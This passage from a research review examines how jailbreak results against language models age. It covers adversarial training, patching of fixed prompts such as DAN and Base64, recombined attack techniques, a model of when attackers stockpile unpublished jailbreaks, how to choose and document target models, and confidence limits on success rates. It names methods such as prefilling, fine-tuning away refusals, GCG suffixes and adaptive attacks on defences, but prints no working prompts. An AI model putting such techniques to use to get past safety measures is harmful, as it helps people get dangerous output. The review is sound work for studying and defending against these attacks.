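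The researchers then trained the models on attacked examples. Within five rounds, attack success rates on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to become equally resistant. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, which already had safety training, the larger ones were consistently harder to jailbreak. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from the same safety training. If they are right, size offers little protection without that training.

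### Testing the possible causes

The attacker's level of access most clearly separates the findings that lasted from those that didn't. Prefilling, fine-tuning, suffix searches and image attacks all still work for someone who has the model's weights. For these methods, access is a better predictor of success than the target model's size or age.

Targeted patching best explains what happened to fixed prompts such as DAN and to simple codes such as Base64. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples, it resisted all three of their attacks much better but became worse at three ordinary classification tasks. That loss may be why developers don't simply keep adding such examples. Davies likewise credits recent progress mainly to effort and investment by developers.

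Patching can't explain why optimised images rarely worked on closed models in the first place. An attack that depends on one model's weights tends to exploit features that other models don't share. Attacks found without the weights can have the same problem, as the prompts that TAP found for Vicuna did, because any search against a single model selects for prompts that suit that model. Methods like TAP lasted better because an attacker can repeat the search on a new model without access to its weights.

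Some attacks work only on models capable enough to follow them, so greater capability can make a model more vulnerable. But once a model can follow an attack, capability alone doesn't determine whether it refuses. For example, GPT-OSS-120B resisted most attacks far better than the more capable GPT-5.1.

Some findings seemed stronger at first than they did later because of lenient judges and unequal numbers of tries. A change of judge can therefore look like a change in the models, but it can't explain the differences between models in the study by Fang and colleagues, which used the same judge throughout.

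Whether a finding lasted therefore depended more often on access to the model and on whether developers had patched the specific attack than on the model's size or capability. But the evidence for patching is mostly indirect, because companies rarely disclose which attacks they trained against.

### New attacks from old techniques

Many new attacks reuse parts of old ones. Fang and colleagues classified their 30 attacks by how each disguises the request. Eleven put it in a story, role or other context, and another 11 hide it in a code or puzzle. Wei and colleagues had already tested role play and encodings in 2023. The categories are broad, so the later attacks may still contain new ideas.

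Attempts to build attacks from known techniques are stronger evidence. Timm and colleagues jailbroke two of four frontier systems by combining mostly public techniques, and the AI agents in *Claudini* also mainly combined published algorithms. A technique can therefore remain useful as a component long after the prompt that introduced it stops working.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models this idea as a contest in which an attacker combines skills to hide a harmful intention and a defender tries to detect it. The attacker's best strategy in the model closely resembles many existing jailbreak methods, which makes it less surprising that researchers keep arriving at similar attacks. The attacker also has an inherent advantage in the model, but this is a theoretical result, not a measurement of real systems.

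If most new attacks are combinations, developers might do better to train against the components than against each finished prompt. It is unclear how well this would generalise, because even a small change in form can defeat training against a known technique. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist suffixes and then moved the attacking text. Large models kept most of their resistance when the text was near the end of the prompt, but no model resisted reliably when it was at the beginning.

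Academic incentives may also make recombination look more common than it is. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) criticises researchers for producing slightly better attacks on known weaknesses instead of looking for new kinds of weakness. It points out that researchers still test models with the original GCG, not its marginally improved successors. Many-shot prompting is an example of an attack that isn't just a recombination of older ones, because it became practical only when context windows grew.

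### Attacks that nobody has published

All of these conclusions are based on attacks that someone has revealed. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that the strongest attacks may be missing from this evidence, because using a jailbreak makes it easier for a developer to find and patch it. An attacker who expects much better models soon may prefer to hold a jailbreak back until then.

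The argument uses a simple model. Suppose a secret jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every *h* months. Suppose also that model capability doubles every *τ* months, and that each doubling adds as much to the value of an attack as it has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

The attacker should wait *h*/ln 2 − *τ* months, where *h* is the jailbreak's half-life in months, or not wait at all if that is negative. The essay takes *τ* to be about 4.3 months, based on an estimate by the research organisation METR of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing. The best wait is therefore about 13 months if the half-life is a year, and zero if it is under three months.

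The answer depends heavily on the half-life of secret jailbreaks, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once. Someone who can use it quietly today and again next year has less reason to wait, and a criminal who needs money now may not wait at all. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no data.

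*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in records of ordinary use were not significantly more complex than normal conversations, and that their complexity stayed stable over time while the models' replies became less toxic. This counts against the idea that typical users are getting better at attacking models, but a jailbreak that someone was holding in reserve would not appear in such records.

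Specialists' results are more relevant to well-resourced attackers, who can probably also develop methods that aren't in any public collection. AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks for hacking requests before GPT-5.6 launched, whereas combinations of mostly public techniques failed on the released GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests also differed in other ways.

Publication can also bias the public record the other way, because researchers have little reason to write up failed attacks. The record therefore probably overstates how well a typical new attack works and understates what the best attackers can do.

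## How to choose target models for a jailbreak study

The models researchers test determine what a jailbreak study can show about later systems. Audits of published research suggest that many studies use models well behind the best available, and that many draw conclusions about AI in general.

### What researchers test

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers published from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest model available to the public at the time of testing. They measured the gap on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

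The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. With other assumed delays, the median gap ranged from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median was only 3.5 points, though researchers who report dates may also be more careful about using recent models.

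About half of the audited abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about AI in general, not just the models tested. The audit covers applied fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, but not jailbreak papers, so the figures for those could be better or worse.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined in detail 40 studies that appeared in the year to July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study came out. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model family already had a successor. Only seven studies identified a model version precisely, and only three clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, so these counts don't show how common each problem is in general.

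Preprints in this sample used much newer models than journal articles did, with a median model age of 56 days compared with 395. But the newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old, so a recent paper does not necessarily cover recent models.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 72 papers on language models, is closer to jailbreak research. The papers came from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and about half were on the security or safety of the models themselves. In 47% of the papers, the researchers extended at least some of their findings to models they had not tested. 74% did not give enough detail to identify the exact model version used, and none of those discussed the problem.

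A table by Fang and colleagues, comparing their 30 rebuilt jailbreak attacks with the published results, gives a rough count of the models used in recent work. Twelve entries, from 11 papers, date from August to December 2025. Fang and colleagues matched ten of these to GPT-4o, one to GPT-4 and one to GPT-4.1. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

The table lists only one model per attack, and Fang and colleagues normally picked the most recent GPT-family model in the original paper's main results table. The papers may also have tested Claude, Gemini or open models, or put newer GPT models in other tables. But if Fang and colleagues followed this rule, the main results behind those ten entries included no GPT model newer than GPT-4o. Their choice of papers may also matter, because researchers who use established test sets such as AdvBench may be more likely to use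 older models too.

### Reasons to use small or old models

Small open models take little compute to run, which matters for attacks such as GCG that need many runs. Methods developed on them can also work on bigger models, as in *Claudini*.

Some questions also require more access than companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give outsiders to their closed models. Finding the refusal direction required reading and editing activations, and Schaeffer and colleagues' tests of image transfer required changing how models were trained.

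Open models also make results repeatable. Companies often change closed models without announcing it, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, an essay on why research into attacks and defences has made so little progress. A commercial product may also contain several filters, so outsiders can't tell which part of the system they are measuring. Two teams that test the same product a month apart may get different results and have no way to find out why.

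Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are studying a real-world vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding. For scientific understanding, they favour narrow, well-defined problems, even artificial ones, because researchers can measure progress on them. A small open model is a reasonable target for that kind of work.

Publishing an attack on a weak model can also be safer, since the model's harmful answers are less likely to be useful. A prompt that worked only on a retired commercial model endangers almost nobody. A researcher who finds a working prompt for a current commercial system can warn the company and wait for a fix before publishing, but that doesn't help with strong open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

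### What small and old models can miss

A small model may lack an ability that an attack needs, and it usually runs without safety classifiers. Results also depend on which small model is used, since Vicuna was exceptionally easy to jailbreak and Llama 2 exceptionally hard. Fang and colleagues warn that conclusions from any single model may not generalise. One of the attacks they rebuilt succeeded every time on Qwen3-14B but never on GPT-OSS-120B.

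Javier Rando, lead author of the essay on slow progress, argues in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that new attacks should target systems that developers have trained to resist jailbreaks or claim are resistant. He says findings from other systems probably won't transfer. Some of his colleagues replied that even slightly better attacks on known weaknesses bring people into the field and build shared knowledge. Rando largely agrees, but would still prefer that people work on more promising problems.

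A study can use both an open model and a current commercial system as targets. This follows Rando's advice to test well-defended systems and addresses the complaint that closed systems make research hard to repeat. Other researchers can check the explanation on the open model, and the commercial system tests whether the attack matters in practice.

An old closed model such as GPT-4o is harder to justify as a target. Outsiders can't inspect its weights or keep a copy, and results on it don't describe current products. It is still useful mainly for comparing results with earlier papers, and most researchers will soon be unable to do that.

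OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 that Zou and colleagues attacked. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an independent guide, lists October 23, 2026 for several GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models and for the first GPT-4o snapshot. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027. After a shutdown, the models will stop accepting ordinary requests, though some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity.

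These retirements affect judges as well as targets. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to score all the attacks in their main comparison. Anyone who repeats the comparison after January will probably need a new judge too, and will then have trouble telling whether different results come from the models or the scoring.

Researchers can also lose the special access that some experiments need. From January 6, 2027, even existing customers of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning platform won't be able to start new training jobs. Researchers then can't use the platform to test whether fine-tuning on a few harmful examples still removes a model's refusals, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

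Anthropic acknowledges in *Model deprecations* that retirement removes models researchers need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which may be enough time for a last set of tests but is much shorter than a typical publication process. As an exception, paid subscribers can still use Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic has formally retired.

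### Matching the target to the claim

Iacono argues that different kinds of claim go out of date at different speeds. Success rates, rankings and findings about what a product refuses can change with the next release. A pattern of errors or the mechanism behind it may last longer, even if the rates change. Iacono presents this as a proposal and has not tested how well it predicts which findings last. It fits the history of jailbreaks, in which the explanations generally lasted longer than the prompts.

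The choice of target should therefore start from the claim. The table covers four common ones.

| Claim | Suitable targets | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism makes an attack work | Open models from several families that can follow the attack | The same model with and without the suspected cause |
| Success changes with model size | Several sizes from each of at least two families | Plain requests and attacks at every size |
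| A current system is vulnerable | That system, with its normal safeguards on | Plain requests sent in the same period |
| A defence works | The same model with and without the defence | Old attacks and attacks redesigned for the defence |

Small models can be enough to support a claim about a mechanism, because researchers can change only the suspected cause on a model of almost any size. Wei and colleagues, for example, swapped an agreeing opening for a plain greeting. The claim becomes much stronger if the mechanism also correctly predicts a result on a model from another family that the researchers did not use to develop the idea.

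A claim about the effect of model size needs more controls, because a developer's small and large models may also differ in other ways. For example, people often quantise open models, which means compressing them by storing each weight with fewer bits. Evertz and colleagues tested how quantisation affected attacks that tried to make a model reveal a secret key. On one version of CodeLlama 7B, the attacks succeeded 18% of the time without quantisation and 70% with the heaviest quantisation.

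Compression did not always make models more vulnerable. On one version of Llama 2 7B, the success rate fell from 6.1% to 1.6%, and two differently packaged versions of the same model sometimes gave very different results. Revealing a key differs from helping with a harmful task, so compression may affect jailbreaks differently. But a study that compresses only some of its models, as Pal's did, can't separate the effect of size from that of compression.

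A claim that a current product is vulnerable needs to be tested on that product. A company's small model is not a reliable substitute for its best one, as the cipher tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed. An open model from another developer is even less reliable. For example, the prompt injections that Hofer and colleagues found on a small Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5.

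Researchers need to record exactly what they tested. In the secret-key experiment, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the January 2024 snapshot. Reporting only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" would have hidden this more than threefold difference. Researchers also need to report the date, the access route (such as the API or the chat website), any system message and the number of tries.

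Attack success can also depend on whether the model's reasoning mode is on. Turning it on halved the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, but Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether the researchers had used it.

A product name doesn't always identify the model that answered. Iacono notes that when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggers its safeguards, Anthropic may pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers could attack one model and unknowingly score another model's answer. This could make a result about Fable 5's own refusals meaningless, though it may not matter for a claim about the product, since a user would get the same answer.

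The main decision in testing a defence is which attacks to use. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defence, they chose a suitable method (automated search, reinforcement learning or human testers) and adapted it. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

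The original evaluations had typically used fixed lists of known attack prompts, or standard algorithms run with small budgets and not adapted to the defence. A list of old prompts has much the same problem as an old target model. The prompts worked on some model when they were new, but a developer may since have trained against them, so a low success rate doesn't show what the new defence adds. Testing the same model without the defence would show whether the prompts already fail.

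Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers can break these defences, but they deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so their results don't show that attackers with less could do the same. A defence that lengthens an attack from minutes to days may still be worth having, so a study should report how much time and computing power the attacker used, and how often the defended system refuses harmless requests.

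Fang and colleagues suggest using a small but varied set of attacks instead of one representative method. For a general claim about a system, that set might include a reworded request, an encoded request and a conversation written by a strong attacking model. The study should report the best attack's result as well as the average because, as Rando and colleagues argue, developers may have reduced typical failures while barely improving security against the strongest attacks.

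### A worked example

In a made-up example, a team uses an open 8B model to develop a new way of rewording harmful requests. The team then tests the finished attack on 50 new requests and four target models, with one try per request.

| Target model | Plain requests | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Open 8B model used to develop the attack | 3 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Open 70B model from the same family | 1 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
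| Open 30B model from another family | 2 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Current frontier system with its filters on | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The attack worked on open models from two families, including two models that the team didn't use during development. The team can't yet explain why it works. To find out, they would need to test a version of the prompts that removes the suspected cause and changes as little else as possible.

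The results also don't establish that larger models resist the attack better. The attack succeeded less often on the 70B model (40%) than on the 8B model (72%), but the 70B model also refused more of the plain requests. Pal's measure, the change in log-odds, is 3.7 for the 8B model and 3.5 for the 70B model, which suggests that the attack had a similar effect on both. That comparison is fragile too, because the 70B model's figure would have dropped to 2.8 if it had answered one more plain request. The team would need more requests and more model sizes to find a trend.

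The result on the frontier system is the easiest to misread. Suppose the attack has a true success rate *p* on requests of this kind. The chance of seeing no successes in 50 independent tries is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time, the team solves

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Zero successes are therefore compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The next table shows how slowly the limit falls as the number of tries grows.

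| Tries without a success | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A 5.8% success rate could be serious if an attacker can keep trying. With 20 independent tries per request, the attack would succeed at least once on about 70% of requests. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the team should check this figure by sending the same requests several times.

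The 5.8% limit also assumes that the 50 requests are a fair sample and that the judge makes no mistakes. If many requests are near-duplicates, as in AdvBench, 50 of them contain less information than 50 different ones. If the judge misses 24% of real jailbreaks, as the judge in Timm and colleagues' study did, the limit rises to about 7.6%. The limit applies only to the attack as the team ran it, not to a redesigned version.

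The team should therefore adapt the attack to the frontier system. Suppose it uses 500 prompts to do this on one set of requests, then tries the new version once on each of 100 fresh requests, and four attempts succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 10%, so the rate is low but not zero. Testing on fresh requests matters because the team may have tuned the attack to quirks of the first set.

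An accurate summary would include the system's name and version, the test dates, and the results for both attacks. The original attack succeeded on none of 50 requests, and the adapted attack succeeded on four of 100 after being tuned with 500 prompts. "Frontier models resist our attack" would be wrong, and "large language models are vulnerable to our attack" would hide the large difference between the open models and the commercial system. If all four successes were about fraud, the summary should include that too, because the result would reveal little about requests on biological weapons.

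By the time the paper comes out, the frontier system may have a successor. Iacono recommends that researchers choose a small set of important test cases in advance and repeat them on the new model. They would publish the new results as a dated addendum and leave the original results unchanged. If they can't rerun the tests, a note listing the models released since then would at least warn readers that the results may be out of date.

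Iacono has not tested whether such small reruns predict the results of full ones. For jailbreaks, small reruns are better at showing that an attack still works than at showing that it no longer does. If the team repeats 20 requests, one clearly harmful answer shows that the attack still works at least sometimes, but if there are none, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%.
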